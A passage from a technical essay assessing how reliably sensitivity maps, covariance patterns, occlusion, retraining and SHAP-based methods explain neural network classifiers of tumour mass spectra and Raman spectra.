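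The advantage was much larger on the lung–pancreas task, at 12.2 points on single spectra, and the network classified almost every core correctly. Judged by accuracy alone, this network would be the more trustworthy of the two.

### Peaks at the lung cancer markers

Behrmann argues that averaging sensitivity maps makes sense for mass spectra because peaks stay in the same place, apart from small misalignments. In photographs the same object can appear anywhere, so averaging their maps mostly produces a blur. The published map for lung subtypes is an average over spectra, with positive values favouring adenocarcinoma and negative values favouring squamous cell carcinoma.

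Behrmann and colleagues found a positive peak at m/z 1406.6, which they matched to cytokeratin 7, and a negative peak at 1410.7, which they matched to cytokeratin 5. Both signs agree with the antibody stains, in which cytokeratin 7 is more common in adenocarcinomas and cytokeratin 5/6 in squamous tumours. The network was trained only on spectra and diagnoses, and any of its roughly 27,000 inputs could have produced a peak.

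The result is more convincing because these two peaks are only about four m/z units apart. A raised baseline or a thicker matrix coating would tend to lift both. A network that responded only to the overall intensity in this region would have sensitivities of the same sign at both peaks.

Overlap between the isotope series isn't a serious problem. A peptide at m/z 1406.6 has its fifth isotope peak close to 1410.6, but if the peptide has sixty carbon atoms, that peak is less than 1% as high as the first. The two peaks could still have opposite signs if the network subtracted one to cancel noise in the other. The antibody stains link each protein to the tumour type separately, which makes this less likely to be the whole explanation.

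The map also had peaks at m/z 1821.8 and 1877.8, matched to cytokeratin 15, and at 1905.9, matched to HSP27, a protein that cells produce under stress. Pathologists don't usually stain for either protein to distinguish the two lung cancers. Two peaks from cytokeratin 15 are better evidence than one, because a network that had detected a real difference in a protein would probably respond to more than one of its peptides. All of this assumes that the peaks were identified correctly, and at least the one near 1406.6 could instead come from cytokeratin 6A.

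According to the Chinese review, the features the network recovered had already been reported for the same data. Earlier researchers had found them without a neural network, so the agreement supports the map as a description of the network. It adds little to the evidence that the proteins differ between the tumours, because it involves no new patients.

The diagnoses may not be independent of the markers. Etmann and colleagues mention antibody stains among the information a pathologist can use to label training spectra. If pathologists used cytokeratin 5/6 to label some of these tumours, a network trained to reproduce their labels would have an additional reason to respond to cytokeratin 5. The network would still be relying on the marker, but the match would partly show that it had learned the pathologists' criteria, and would be weaker evidence that those criteria are correct.

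Taken at face value, the map is evidence that the network relies on these peaks, at least when their heights change slightly. The antibody stains are evidence that cytokeratins 5 and 7 are associated with the tumour types. Neither shows how much accuracy the network would lose without the peaks. A network could respond to cytokeratin 5 in the expected direction and still get most of its accuracy from hundreds of weaker signals elsewhere in the spectrum.

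### An implausible pattern in the more accurate network

The map for lung against pancreas was harder to connect with biology. It had peaks at m/z 836.5, 852.4 and 868.5, which Behrmann and colleagues did not identify. Between about m/z 2100 and 2900, the map oscillated in a way they considered biologically implausible.

The unidentified peaks may not be artefacts and could come from a single peptide carrying zero, one or two extra oxygen atoms. The gaps between them are 15.9 and 16.1 m/z units, and an oxygen atom has a mass of 16.0 daltons. Collagen, the main protein of connective tissue, would be a natural candidate because it is rich in amino acids with an added oxygen. A difference in collagen would be a real biological difference, but it might reflect how much connective tissue the cores contained rather than the type of tumour cell. This is only a guess from the spacing, and testing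 it would require MS/MS identification.

The oscillation's width makes it more worrying. A peptide produces a compact series of peaks a few m/z units wide, but this pattern extended over about 800 units. Etmann and colleagues expect isolated peaks in a map to come from specific ions, and large continuous intervals to come from something like a difference in baseline between the classes.

Lung and pancreas tissue lay on separate microarrays, an obvious source of such a difference, so the measurement run was a possible confounder. Etmann and colleagues note that small differences can enter at every step of tissue preparation and measurement and can add up.

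Testing on new microarrays did not remove this problem. Behrmann and colleagues divided the data into four parts by microarray, trained on three and tested on the fourth, so a network could not succeed by memorising the peculiarities of one microarray. But suppose all the lung microarrays were prepared in one month and all the pancreas microarrays in another. Any difference between the two months would also appear in the test data, and a network that used it would score just as highly.

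The argument for sensitivity maps is strongest here because the classifier's 100% accuracy on cores did not reveal a problem, and another test with the same layout would not have revealed one either. The map gave a specific reason for doubt and a range of m/z values to investigate. It required no new samples, which are expensive and, for rare tumours, may not exist.

Still, an oscillation in the map doesn't have to mean that the network's decisions depend much on that region. Neighbouring bins usually rise and fall together, and opposite sensitivities in neighbouring bins then largely cancel. Suppose part of the score is x₁ − x₂, where both intensities have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of ρ. The standard deviation of the difference is

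√(2(1 − ρ))

The map would show values of +1 and −1 for the two bins, but with ρ = 0.99 the pair moves the score on real spectra only about 14% as much as either bin would alone. An oscillating stretch of the map can therefore look more important than it is.

The same pattern matters a great deal if it arises because the network exploits a shift between measurement runs. If the peaks in the pancreas measurements lay slightly to the right of those in the lung measurements, the left side of each peak would be lower and the right side higher. A network could detect this shift by giving the two sides opposite weights. Since peptide peaks recur about every dalton, the weights would alternate along the axis. The map alone can't distinguish this from a harmless oscillation, because it shows only the sensitivities and not how the bins vary together.

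### Weaknesses in the study's design

Each published map describes a single network. Behrmann and colleagues trained IsotopeNet four times on each of the four divisions of the data, for sixteen networks per task, and mapped the best run on the best division. That is reasonable for showing what a successful network does, but networks with similar accuracy can rely on different peaks, particularly when several peptides of one protein carry the same information. The result would be much stronger if cytokeratin 5 stood out in all sixteen maps than if it stood out in three.

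The maps also average over the training spectra. The lung subtype network classified these with a balanced accuracy of about 95%, compared with 84.5% on new spectra, so some of what it learned was specific to the training data. The average map could therefore include sensitivities that help classify the training spectra but not a new patient's. A second map computed from the test spectra would have shown whether the marker peaks also stood out for new patients, though it would not have removed such sensitivities from the network.

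It is also uncertain whether the published maps use the probability, as in the 2017 preprint, or the logit, as Etmann and colleagues report. Etmann and colleagues cite the 2018 journal article, so the definition may have changed between the preprint and the article. In the article's abstract, Behrmann and colleagues mention only a "sensitivity analysis".

If the maps do use probabilities, borderline spectra get more weight. This probably affects the lung–pancreas map more, because that network was more accurate and so presumably more confident. The oscillation could then come mainly from a small group of borderline spectra, perhaps from spots without tumour cells, and be weak evidence of how the network classified the rest.

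The method computes a derivative, which gives only the effect of a vanishingly small increase in each intensity. Later descriptions have made it sound more like an experiment than it was. *Computational Mass Spectrometry Imaging in the Era of AI*, a 2026 review, describes it as artificially inflating each intensity and measuring the effect on the network's confidence.

The study had no control model to show what a map looks like when a network has learned nothing useful. If the derivatives were random numbers of similar size, scaling them by σₖ, the standard deviation of each bin, would still make the map largest at the most variable peaks, and a protein that differs strongly between tumour types will often produce such a peak. Training a network on shuffled diagnoses would show how much of the map comes from the scaling alone. Random derivatives would not explain why cytokeratins 5 and 7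 both have the expected sign, but both would match by chance one time in four.

Behrmann and colleagues did not test their explanation of the implausible pattern by experiment, although the journal article's abstract states that the analysis revealed "confounding factors". The most direct test would be to put lung and pancreas tumours on the same microarrays and retrain the classifier. If the measurement runs were responsible, the oscillation should shrink and the accuracy should probably fall. The group's next study, which used data from two laboratories, instead restricted what the classifier could use.

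## The case that a gradient does not show what matters

A large value in a sensitivity map may mean that the bin carries information about the disease, that the network relies on an artefact, or that the bin helps the network remove noise from another bin. Researchers who compare the map with known markers usually consider only the first two explanations. Critics have also pointed out that some gradients can change while every prediction stays the same, that some maps look convincing even when the network's weights are random, and that some attribution methods can do no better than guessing. Most of this work used photographs or brain recordings, and not all of it applies to averaged gradients of spectra.

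### Empty bins with large gradients

The objection about noise comes from brain imaging. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, describe one sensor that records a brain signal plus a disturbance such as the heartbeat, and another that records only the disturbance. The best classifier subtracts the second recording from the first, so it gives both sensors weights of the same size, although only the first picks up the signal.

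The baseline of a mass spectrum, the slowly varying background under the peaks, can play the part of the heartbeat. Suppose bin 1 lies on a marker peak and bin 2 on an empty stretch of the axis nearby:

x₁ = s + n, x₂ = n

Here s is the marker's contribution, +1 in squamous tumours and −1 in adenocarcinomas, and n is the height of the baseline. Both are measured relative to their averages. The two tumour types are equally common, so s has a variance of 1. The baseline has a variance of 4 and doesn't depend on the tumour type. The classifier f = x₁ − x₂ recovers s exactly, so it makes no mistakes.

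The classifier's gradient is (1, −1) for every spectrum. The standard deviations of the two bins are √5 and 2, so the scaled gradient is about (2.24, −2). The intensity in bin 2, the empty bin, carries no information about the tumour, but someone reading this map would conclude that the bin matters almost as much as the marker and that a high intensity there indicates adenocarcinoma.

Bin 2 is useful only in combination with bin 1. A value of x₁ = 1 could come from a squamous tumour with n = 0 or from an adenocarcinoma with n = 2, and x₂ distinguishes the two cases. *cc-Shapley* (2026) calls this collider bias. The marker bin is a collider because both the tumour and the baseline influence it. Once its value is known, each of these unrelated causes gives information about the other.

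The uninformative input can even get the larger weight. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, the first channel has a correlation of 0.83 with the class and the second only 0.04. The best linear classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first, and its output has a correlation of 0.92 with the class. Multiplying each weight by its channel's standard deviation, as Behrmann and colleagues did for spectra, would give about 1.8 for the first channel and 0.8 for the second. This reverses the order only because the second channel varies so little. The scaling hardly helps in the baseline example.

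Forcing most of the weights to zero does not solve the problem either, since the classifier may need the suppressor to work well. Haufe and colleagues simulated 64 channels in which 10% of the data was signal, 60% a distractor and 30% other noise. The correlation between the weights of a logistic regression and the true pattern of the signal was 0.44 for ordinary weights and 0.65 for sparse ones.

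Switching to another attribution method usually doesn't solve the problem either. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2021) generated 100 datasets of small images with the signal in the left half and a distractor that extended into the right. LRP, LIME (which fits a simple model around one prediction) and shuffling all gave importance to the right half, where no pixel carried information about the class. Shuffling gave more importance to a corner with only the distractor than to a corner with only the signal. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* derives formulas for a two-input problem and shows the same for integrated gradients. The methods that gave the suppressor a score of zero all used the correlations in the training data.

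### What the classifier relies on

A defender of sensitivity maps can accept all of this. If the intensity in bin 2 rises by one unit while bin 1 stays fixed, the output falls by one unit, so the map correctly shows that the classifier relies on bin 2. The map is wrong only if it is read as a list of biomarkers. Wilming and colleagues themselves distinguish a feature's influence on a model from its association with the target.

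Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, worry that people will confuse an input's influence on a model with its association with the disease. Suppose a blood marker has a different normal level in men and women, and a model subtracts that level before making a diagnosis. A doctor who sees that sex influences the model may conclude that the disease is more common in one sex, even if it isn't. They therefore propose the statistical association property, which requires that an input get a non-zero score only if it is associated with the target. They argue that a method without this property can't reliably support quality control, because an expert can't tell whether the model's use of a surprising input is a fault.

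They also question whether such a model "uses" the suppressor at all. In one of their examples, as in the baseline example, the output is statistically independent of the suppressor. If the laboratory changed whatever produces the baseline, both bins would shift by the same amount t, and the output would change by t − t = 0. So the classifier relies on the intensity recorded in bin 2, but changes in the baseline don't affect its output.

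The gradient contains enough information to see this, provided the researcher knows how the disturbance affects the spectrum. If a small disturbance changes bin k by vₖ, the output changes by approximately

Σₖ vₖ ∂f/∂xₖ

For the baseline, v = (1, 1), so the sum is zero. A researcher who reads the bins one at a time would miss this cancellation. Calculating the sum requires an estimate of v, which could come from repeated measurements of the same tissue with different matrix coatings.

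When maps are used to find artefacts, a large value in a part of the spectrum where no molecule should produce a signal can mean that the network exploits an artefact or that it has learned to remove one. *Feature salience* (2026) similarly argues that watermarks in photographs can receive a high score merely because the network uses them to cancel noise. A first check is to compare the average intensity of the suspicious bins between the classes. If it is the same, a confounder that shifts those intensities is unlikely. If it differs, as it might when lung and pancreas tissue lie on separate microarrays, there is much stronger reason to suspect that the network exploits an artefact.

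Many laboratories subtract an estimated baseline before they train a classifier. Doing this well makes the network less likely to learn the subtraction itself, but it doesn't remove every shared disturbance. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) tested several transformations that reduce the correlations between inputs, and only one, partial regression, removed the suppressor's influence in a two-input example.

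### Covariances in place of gradients

Haufe and colleagues offer a correction for linear classifiers. It replaces the weight of each input with a measure of how that input varies together with the output:

aₖ = Cov(xₖ, f) / Var(f)

They call the result an activation pattern. It is also the slope from a regression of input k on the output. For all inputs together, the covariances are the product of the inputs' covariance matrix and the weights. In the baseline example, x₁ has variance 5, x₂ has variance 4 and their covariance is 4:

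(5 × 1 + 4 × (−1), 4 × 1 + 4 × (−1)) = (1, 0)

The empty bin now gets zero. In the simulation with 64 channels, the patterns had correlations of 0.96 to 0.99 with the true signal.

The correction has a cost, which the three-peak example from the beginning makes visible. The classifier there computes A − B.

| Peak | Gradient | Covariance with the output | Classifier relies on it | Associated with tumour type |
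|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (marker protein) | 1 | 1 | yes | yes |
| B (matrix cluster) | −1 | 0 | yes | no |
| C (marker protein) | 0 | 1 | no | yes |

The gradient is non-zero exactly at the peaks the classifier relies on, whereas the covariance is non-zero exactly at the peaks associated with the tumour type. Peak C has a high covariance with the tumour type although the classifier ignores it. The covariance alone would therefore be less useful than the gradient for checking whether a network uses a known marker.

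The covariance depends on the network only through its outputs. If two networks give each patient the same score, their covariance maps are identical, even if one uses A and the other uses C. For a classifier that makes almost no mistakes, the covariance map is close to the difference between the average spectra of the two classes, which anyone can compute without a network. The map also keeps confounders, because they are associated with tumour type in the training data. The gradient and covariance maps are most useful side by side, because a bin with a large gradient and almost no covariance is probably a suppressor.

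Even this comparison can fail when inputs interact. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, construct an example with two signals, s₁ and s₂, and a disturbance d:

x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d, x₃ = d

The class is positive if s₁ and s₂ have the same sign. The best classifier uses the sign of (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃). The derivative of this product with respect to x₃ is s₁ − s₂, which is almost never zero, so the gradient marks the suppressor x₃ as important. But x₁ and x₂ are not individually associated with the class either, because each signal is positive equally often in both classes. A strict test of each input's association with the class would dismiss all three. For this reason, *cc-Shapley* argues that such tests are not enough to define importance.

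Gjølbye and colleagues propose PatternLocal, a local version of the covariance correction. It fits a linear approximation to the network around one sample, then regresses the inputs of nearby training samples on the approximation's output. In the example, it correctly gives x₃ a score of zero. On test images with known answers, it clearly outperformed other attribution methods. However, simple edge detectors did as well or better when sharp-edged shapes could appear anywhere against correlated noise.

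The method needs enough training samples near the one it explains, and it assumes that each input feature means roughly the same thing in every sample. Mass spectra meet the second condition better than photographs do, because their peaks stay in place. Choosing the size of the neighbourhood is harder. It has to be wide enough to contain the correlated noise and narrow enough for the linear approximation to hold. The derivation uses covariances from the whole dataset, but samples in a very small neighbourhood are spread about equally in every direction, so the covariance correction only rescales the gradient.

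### Adding the same function to every logit

The gradient of a single logit can be wrong even about what the classifier relies on. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, add an arbitrary function g of the input to every logit. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so g cancels and every prediction stays the same. But the gradient of each logit changes by the gradient of g. If g is five times the intensity of a matrix peak, the map of either logit increases by 5 at that peak, although the peak's effect on the diagnosis hasn't changed.

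Probability gradients don't have this problem. The old and new networks give the same probability for every possible spectrum, so the gradients of that probability are also the same. The gradient of the logit difference doesn't have the problem either, because g cancels out of the difference.

*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the effect on VGG19, a network that classifies photographs. After the alteration, maps computed from a logit highlighted the upper left corner whatever the photograph showed, while maps computed from the probability didn't change.

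A laboratory has no reason to sabotage its own network this way, but ordinary training doesn't control g either, because the usual loss depends only on the probabilities. What the two logits share is left over from the random starting weights and the course of training. Etmann and colleagues' maps of mass spectra use the logit of the correct class, so a peak in them could reflect something common to both tumour types' logits.

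Srinivas and Fleuret suggest why single-logit maps still tend to look sensible. A logit can be read as a score for how typical an input is of its class, and its gradient then points towards more typical inputs. They tested this by training networks to be better or worse at scoring how typical images are. To see which images each network scored as typical, they generated images by repeatedly following the gradient of a logit, then checked whether a separate classifier could recognise them. The classifier recognised 59% of the images from the standard network but only 16% of those from a network trained to be worse, although the two networks were similarly accurate on real images (78% and 75%). If the same holds for spectra, the gradient for squamous cell carcinoma could highlight peaks that are typical of squamous tumours but no less typical of adenocarcinomas.

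Evidence from photographs is mixed on whether to take gradients of logits or of probabilities. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) favours probabilities. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024), which uses networks with a planted trigger so that the right answer is known, found that gradients of logits located the trigger better. A two-class diagnosis can use the gradient of the logit difference instead, which avoids the drawbacks of both.

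The gradient of a logit difference can still be manipulated. In an appendix, Srinivas and Fleuret add a small, high-frequency wave, ε sin(mx), to the loss, and the same method works on a logit difference. With ε = 0.001 and m = 10,000, the wave moves the score by at most 0.001 but can change the derivative by as much as 10. Averaging signed gradients over many spectra removes most of this error, because the wave is rising in some spectra and falling in others. Over 4,672 independent spectra, the number in the lung subtype task, the typical error would be about 0.1. Averaging absolute values would not remove the error.

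Shifting the input's zero point changes gradient times input but not the plain gradient. In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017), two networks make the same predictions from images whose pixel values run from 0 to 1 for one network and from −1 to 0 for the other. Their gradients are identical.

### Random weights and shuffled labels

A map that looks the same for a trained and an untrained network can't show what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used this idea in two tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back, and compared the maps before and after. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network does no better than chance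 on new images, so its map should differ from that of a network trained on the correct labels.

They used a large network for photographs and smaller ones for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Gradient | passed: the map changed substantially |
| Grad-CAM | passed |
| Guided backpropagation | failed: the map hardly changed with random weights |
| Guided Grad-CAM | failed |
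| Gradient times input, integrated gradients | mixed: the signs changed but the outline of the object remained |

Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient that sets negative values to zero at each ReLU during the backward pass. The maps that failed resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained network.

The mixed result, for gradient times input, is the most relevant to spectra. A bird was still recognisable in the maps after several blocks of layers had been given random weights, because the method multiplies the gradient by the picture. The ranking of pixels by absolute value also stayed similar, but with the signs included, the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. A spectrum multiplied by random gradients would likewise keep its tall peaks.

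Multiplying each derivative by the standard deviation of its bin has a similar effect. Suppose one bin has ten times the standard deviation of another, and the derivatives are random numbers drawn from the same normal distribution. The more variable bin has the larger absolute score with probability (2/π) arctan(10), or about 94%. It would rank first in both of two unrelated random networks about 88% of the time, but the sign of its score would match only half the time.

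Passing these tests shows only that a map depends on the weights and labels, not that it describes the network correctly. The results also depend on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the tests with images containing several objects, only one of which determined the label. Both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation passed, so the tests gave no reason to prefer either.

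### Signals borrowed from other samples

*Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021) examines the stronger assumption that the inputs with the largest gradients are the ones that distinguish the classes. Its test, DiffROAR, trains one network on only the pixels that a map ranks highest and another on only those it ranks lowest. If the map is right, the first network should be more accurate. On four image datasets, gradient maps from ordinary networks often failed this test. Maps from networks trained to withstand small, deliberately chosen changes to their inputs did much better.

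The paper uses a dataset called BlockMNIST to trace one cause. Each image has two blocks, one above the other, and only one contains the signal, the top block in some images and the bottom block in others. The gradient of an ordinary network often highlighted both, because the network had learned from other images that the empty position could contain a signal. The paper calls this feature leakage and proves that it occurs in a simplified version of the task, for very wide networks with one hidden layer.

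Leakage would make a map of a single patient's spectrum misleading. The gradient at the cytokeratin 5 peak could be large even if that patient's tumour contained no cytokeratin 5, because the peak matters in other patients. This is much less of a problem for an average over all patients, which is meant to find positions that matter anywhere in the data. Peaks also stay at the same m/z value, so a leaked signal still appears at the mass of the right molecule.

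### What the impossibility theorems cover

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for any moderately rich class of models, including neural networks, attribution methods that are both complete and linear can fail to improve on random guessing about how a model behaves. A method is complete if its scores add up to the change in output from a baseline, and linear if the scores for a sum of two models are the sums of their separate scores. Integrated gradients and SHAP, which averages an input's contribution over many combinations of the other inputs, have both properties.

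The problem is visible with a single intensity x, a baseline of 0 and an actual value of 2. Compare two networks:

f(x) = x/2, g(x) = 2x − 3 ReLU(x − 1)

The networks f and g both equal 0 at the baseline and 1 at x = 2, so completeness requires a score of 1 for each. But near x = 2, a higher intensity raises f and lowers g, so someone who sees only the score can't tell which effect a higher intensity would have.

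The plain gradient is linear but not complete, so this theorem doesn't cover it. It is ½ for f and −1 for g, which correctly describes how each network responds to a small change in its input. But it can miss the effect of larger changes. A network that ignores a peak and a network whose response to the peak has saturated both have a gradient of zero there, yet removing the peak changes only the saturated network's output. No analysis of that gradient alone can distinguish the two networks, but running each again without the peak can. Bilodeau and colleagues likewise conclude that, once the question is precise, evaluating the model repeatedly can outperform complex attribution methods.

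The theorem shows what can happen within a large class of functions. It does not establish how often trained networks behave like g, and a map can still be informative about the networks that laboratories build. The theorem does mean that completeness, often cited as an advantage of integrated gradients, does not guarantee a correct answer about the effect of a peak.

A newer theorem concerns rankings and applies more directly to redundant peaks. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that when inputs are strongly correlated, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete. "Complete" has a different meaning here, which is that the ranking puts every pair of inputs in order. The proof assumes only that there are equally good models that use the inputs differently. In the three-peak example, A − B and C − B are both perfect classifiers. A faithful ranking places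 A above C for the first and C above A for the second. A stable ranking has to be the same for both, so it can only leave A and C tied.

One possible remedy is to combine the results of many networks. Averaging the gradients of these two classifiers gives ½ for A, −1 for B and ½ for C. The two marker peaks, A and C, now correctly share the same score. But B, the matrix cluster, has the largest absolute value because both classifiers use it to cancel the noise.

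## The case for testing a classifier by changing the spectrum

A sensitivity map predicts how a network's output would respond to a small change in each intensity. A researcher can also make the change, run the network again and observe the response. This is the most direct test of reliance, and it also works for changes too large for a derivative to predict, such as removing a whole peak. The two main difficulties are that the altered spectrum may be unlike any real one, and that another peak may carry the same information as the altered peak.

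### Four ways to change a peak

The simplest method, occlusion, blanks out one stretch of the spectrum at a time and counts a stretch as important if blanking it weakens the prediction. Blake, Gaifulina and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Learning Applied to Raman Spectroscopy for the Detection of Microsatellite Instability*, applied it to a network trained on Raman spectra of colorectal tumours. The network was trained to recognise microsatellite instability, a sign that the cells have lost one of their ways of repairing DNA. The most important regions were 680–710, 800–830 and 870–900 cm⁻¹, which the researchers linked largely to nucleic acids and collagen.

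They had also subtracted the average spectrum of one group from that of the other and labelled 15 peaks in the difference. None of the 15 lies inside the three regions, so comparing average spectra would have produced a different list. But the study had only ten tumours per group, and the network's balanced accuracy was about 61% (73% sensitivity, 49% specificity), so what it responds to is weak evidence about the disease.

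Interpolation replaces the peak with a straight line between the intensities on either side of it. This removes the peak but keeps the background underneath.

Swapping replaces the peak with the same stretch of another patient's spectrum. If that patient has the other tumour type, the researcher can see whether changing this peak alone moves the output towards that type. Swapping at random among all patients is the shuffling test described earlier.

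The fourth method removes the peak from every training and test spectrum and trains a new network on what is left.

| Method | Network tested | Claim tested |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion or interpolation | the original | the network relies on the peak |
| Swapping between two patients | the original | the network relies on the difference between their peaks |
| Swapping at random among all patients | the original | this network's accuracy falls without the peak's information |
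| Removal and retraining | a new one | accuracy falls even if a network can adapt to the loss |

None of these methods can establish that the peak is associated with the disease. Retraining comes closest, but accuracy can also fall because the peak was a suppressor variable or reflected a confounder.

### Spectra that no instrument would record

The main objection to altering a spectrum is that the network may react to how unfamiliar the result looks rather than to the missing peak. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how large this effect can be. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with the average colour, a classifier's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. New classifiers trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.5%, so most of the useful information was still there,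 and the original classifier failed mainly because it had never seen such pictures.

Removing one peak is a much smaller change. The isotope pattern of a peptide covers at most about 43 of the 27,268 bins in Behrmann and colleagues' spectra, or 0.16%. Still, changing a small region can have a large effect if the new values are extreme enough.

Setting a region to zero is usually worse than interpolating across it. Suppose a marker peak rises 30 units above a background of 100, and the network subtracts the background beside the peak from the peak's full height. The score is 130 − 100 = 30. Interpolating across the peak changes it to 100 − 100 = 0, the score of a tumour without the marker. Setting the peak to zero gives 0 − 100 = −100, which no real tumour would produce. It also creates a steep edge on each side of the gap, which a convolutional network may respond to.

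In Raman spectra, a stretch of zeros is misleading because it resembles a region where the detector was saturated, according to *SpecReX* (Blake, Kelly and colleagues, 2025). Zero is a more reasonable value if the laboratory has subtracted the background, but not if it has standardised the spectra, because zero then represents an average intensity.

Interpolation works well for removing a narrow peak with empty bins on both sides. But Raman bands often overlap, and a line drawn between two points on neighbouring bands may leave part of the peak in place or remove part of another band.

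Swapping peaks uses only real intensities, but it can combine them in an impossible way. For example, the earlier classifier computes A − B. In a squamous tumour with a coating shift of −2, peak A has height 9 and peak B has height 8, so the score is +1. An adenocarcinoma with a shift of +2 has a peak A of height 11. Moving that peak into the squamous spectrum raises the score to +3, so the tumour looks more squamous after receiving a peak from an adenocarcinoma. If the adenocarcinoma also has a shift of −2, its peak A has height 7 and the score falls to −1, as it should. Researchers should therefore swap peaks between spectra with similar backgrounds, or swap only the part of the peak above the background.

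### Retraining on the altered spectra

Hooker and colleagues proposed retraining the network on the altered inputs so that they are no longer unfamiliar. The retrained network learns that the replacement value carries no information, so any remaining loss of accuracy should come from the missing information. However, this network is not the one that produced the map.

Hooker and colleagues' test on artificial data shows the consequence. They generated 16 inputs that shared strong noise, only four of which also contained the signal. They then removed inputs in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 without signal. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it didn't fall until the informative inputs began to disappear. They treat the early fall as a false alarm, but the best linear model for these data gives the 12 uninformative inputs non-zero weights to cancel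 the shared noise, so the original model did rely on them. A retrained model could manage without them because it could cancel the noise using only the four informative inputs. The test without retraining therefore better showed which inputs the original model used, although retraining better showed where the signal was.

Hooker and colleagues also used retraining to compare attribution methods on three collections of photographs. Removing the pixels with the highest gradients lowered accuracy less than removing pixels at random, and integrated gradients did no better. These results are weaker evidence against sensitivity maps than they appear, because part of the problem was the sign of the gradients. When the gradients were squared before ranking the pixels, the results were slightly better than random. In the lung tumour map, where negative values favour squamous cell carcinoma, a signed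 ranking would put cytokeratin 5 near the bottom.

The shape of the removed area also affects the result. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, removed half of each photograph in two ways, neither of which used a map. Accuracy after retraining was 71% when they removed scattered pixels and 28% when they removed a single rectangle, because a scattered pixel can largely be inferred from its neighbours. They then blurred the maps of several attribution methods. Blurring cannot add information about the network, but it lowered the retrained accuracy, and so improved the method's score, in 76 of 81 comparisons.

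The same would happen with spectra. A network can reconstruct a single missing bin from the bins beside it, so a map that highlights scattered bins would do badly even if those bins belonged to the right peaks. A fair comparison should remove windows of equal width, and the same windows from every patient's spectrum, since the position of a gap could otherwise reveal the diagnosis.

Retraining large image networks many times is expensive. It is much less of an obstacle for a network as small as IsotopeNet.

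### Peaks that carry the same information

Removing one peak may have no effect because the network can use another. Suppose a network computes max(A, C) − B, where A and C are the two peaks of the marker protein in the three-peak example. A squamous tumour with no coating shift has A = C = 11 and B = 10, so its score is +1. Lowering only A or only C to 9, the height in an adenocarcinoma, leaves the score at +1. Lowering both changes it to −1 and reverses the diagnosis. A researcher who tested the peaks separately would wrongly conclude that the network ignores the marker.

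Retraining has the same weakness, as Hooker and colleagues point out, so the researcher has to change the peaks together.

SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations, deals with redundancy by testing each input in many combinations. Let v(S) be the output when the inputs in a set S keep their values and the researcher replaces the others. With n inputs, the score of input i is

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

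The sum runs over all sets S that don't contain i, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. In the example, with B fixed, v is −1 if the researcher replaces both marker peaks and +1 if at least one remains. Restoring A adds 2 to v when C is missing and nothing when C is present. Each case has a weight of ½, so A gets a score of 1. C also gets 1, and together they account for the whole change of 2.

The number of combinations doubles with each added input. Programs therefore sample combinations at random or use other approximations, and results can vary from run to run. SHAP also needs replacement values, so it is as vulnerable to unrealistic spectra as occlusion is.

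In *Spectral Zones-Based SHAP/LIME*, Contreras, Winterfeld and colleagues (2024) reduce both problems by treating a whole zone of the spectrum as one input. They place the boundaries in the valleys between peaks and replace each zone with the same zone from another real spectrum. They tested this on Raman spectra of eight edible oils, using different bottles for training and testing.

For one spectrum of sesame oil, ordinary SHAP gave opposite signs to neighbouring wavenumbers. The nine highest-ranked of the 584 wavenumbers accounted for only 35% or 43% of the change from the average output, depending on the approximation. With the spectrum divided into 22 zones, the top nine zones accounted for 89%. Some of this improvement is expected, since nine is 41% of the zones but less than 2% of the wavenumbers. More usefully, the three highest zones contained the same peaks that ordinary SHAP had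 picked out, without the alternating signs. *Addressing the AI Black Box Gap in Spectral Analysis*, a July 2026 report in *Spectroscopy*, describes a related method, GRASS, which uses gradients to choose the zones and SHAP to score them.

Zones can't join peaks that are far apart, such as the three cytokeratin 5 peaks. *SHAPCA* (Zhang, Rossberg and colleagues, 2026) groups intensities that vary together, wherever they lie in the spectrum. It first uses sparse principal component analysis to summarise each spectrum as ten components, each a weighted sum of a limited number of intensities. A classifier then learns from the components, SHAP scores them, and the method distributes the scores over the original axis.

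Zhang and colleagues measured stability by training five models on overlapping parts of the data and comparing their explanations of the same test spectra. A cosine similarity of 1 means two explanations have the same pattern. The table gives the results for random forests. The two similarities for the oral Raman data are for healthy tissue and potentially malignant lesions, respectively.

| Data | Measure | Ordinary SHAP | SHAPCA |
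|---|---|---|---|
| Oral tissue, Raman | similarity of class explanations | 0.72 and 0.76 | 0.82 and 0.84 |
| Oral tissue, Raman | similarity for single spectra | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| Oral tissue, Raman | accuracy | 74.0% | 72.3% |
| Six orthopaedic materials, reflected light | similarity for single spectra | 0.69 | 0.98 |
| Six orthopaedic materials, reflected light | accuracy | 94.5% | 93.6% |

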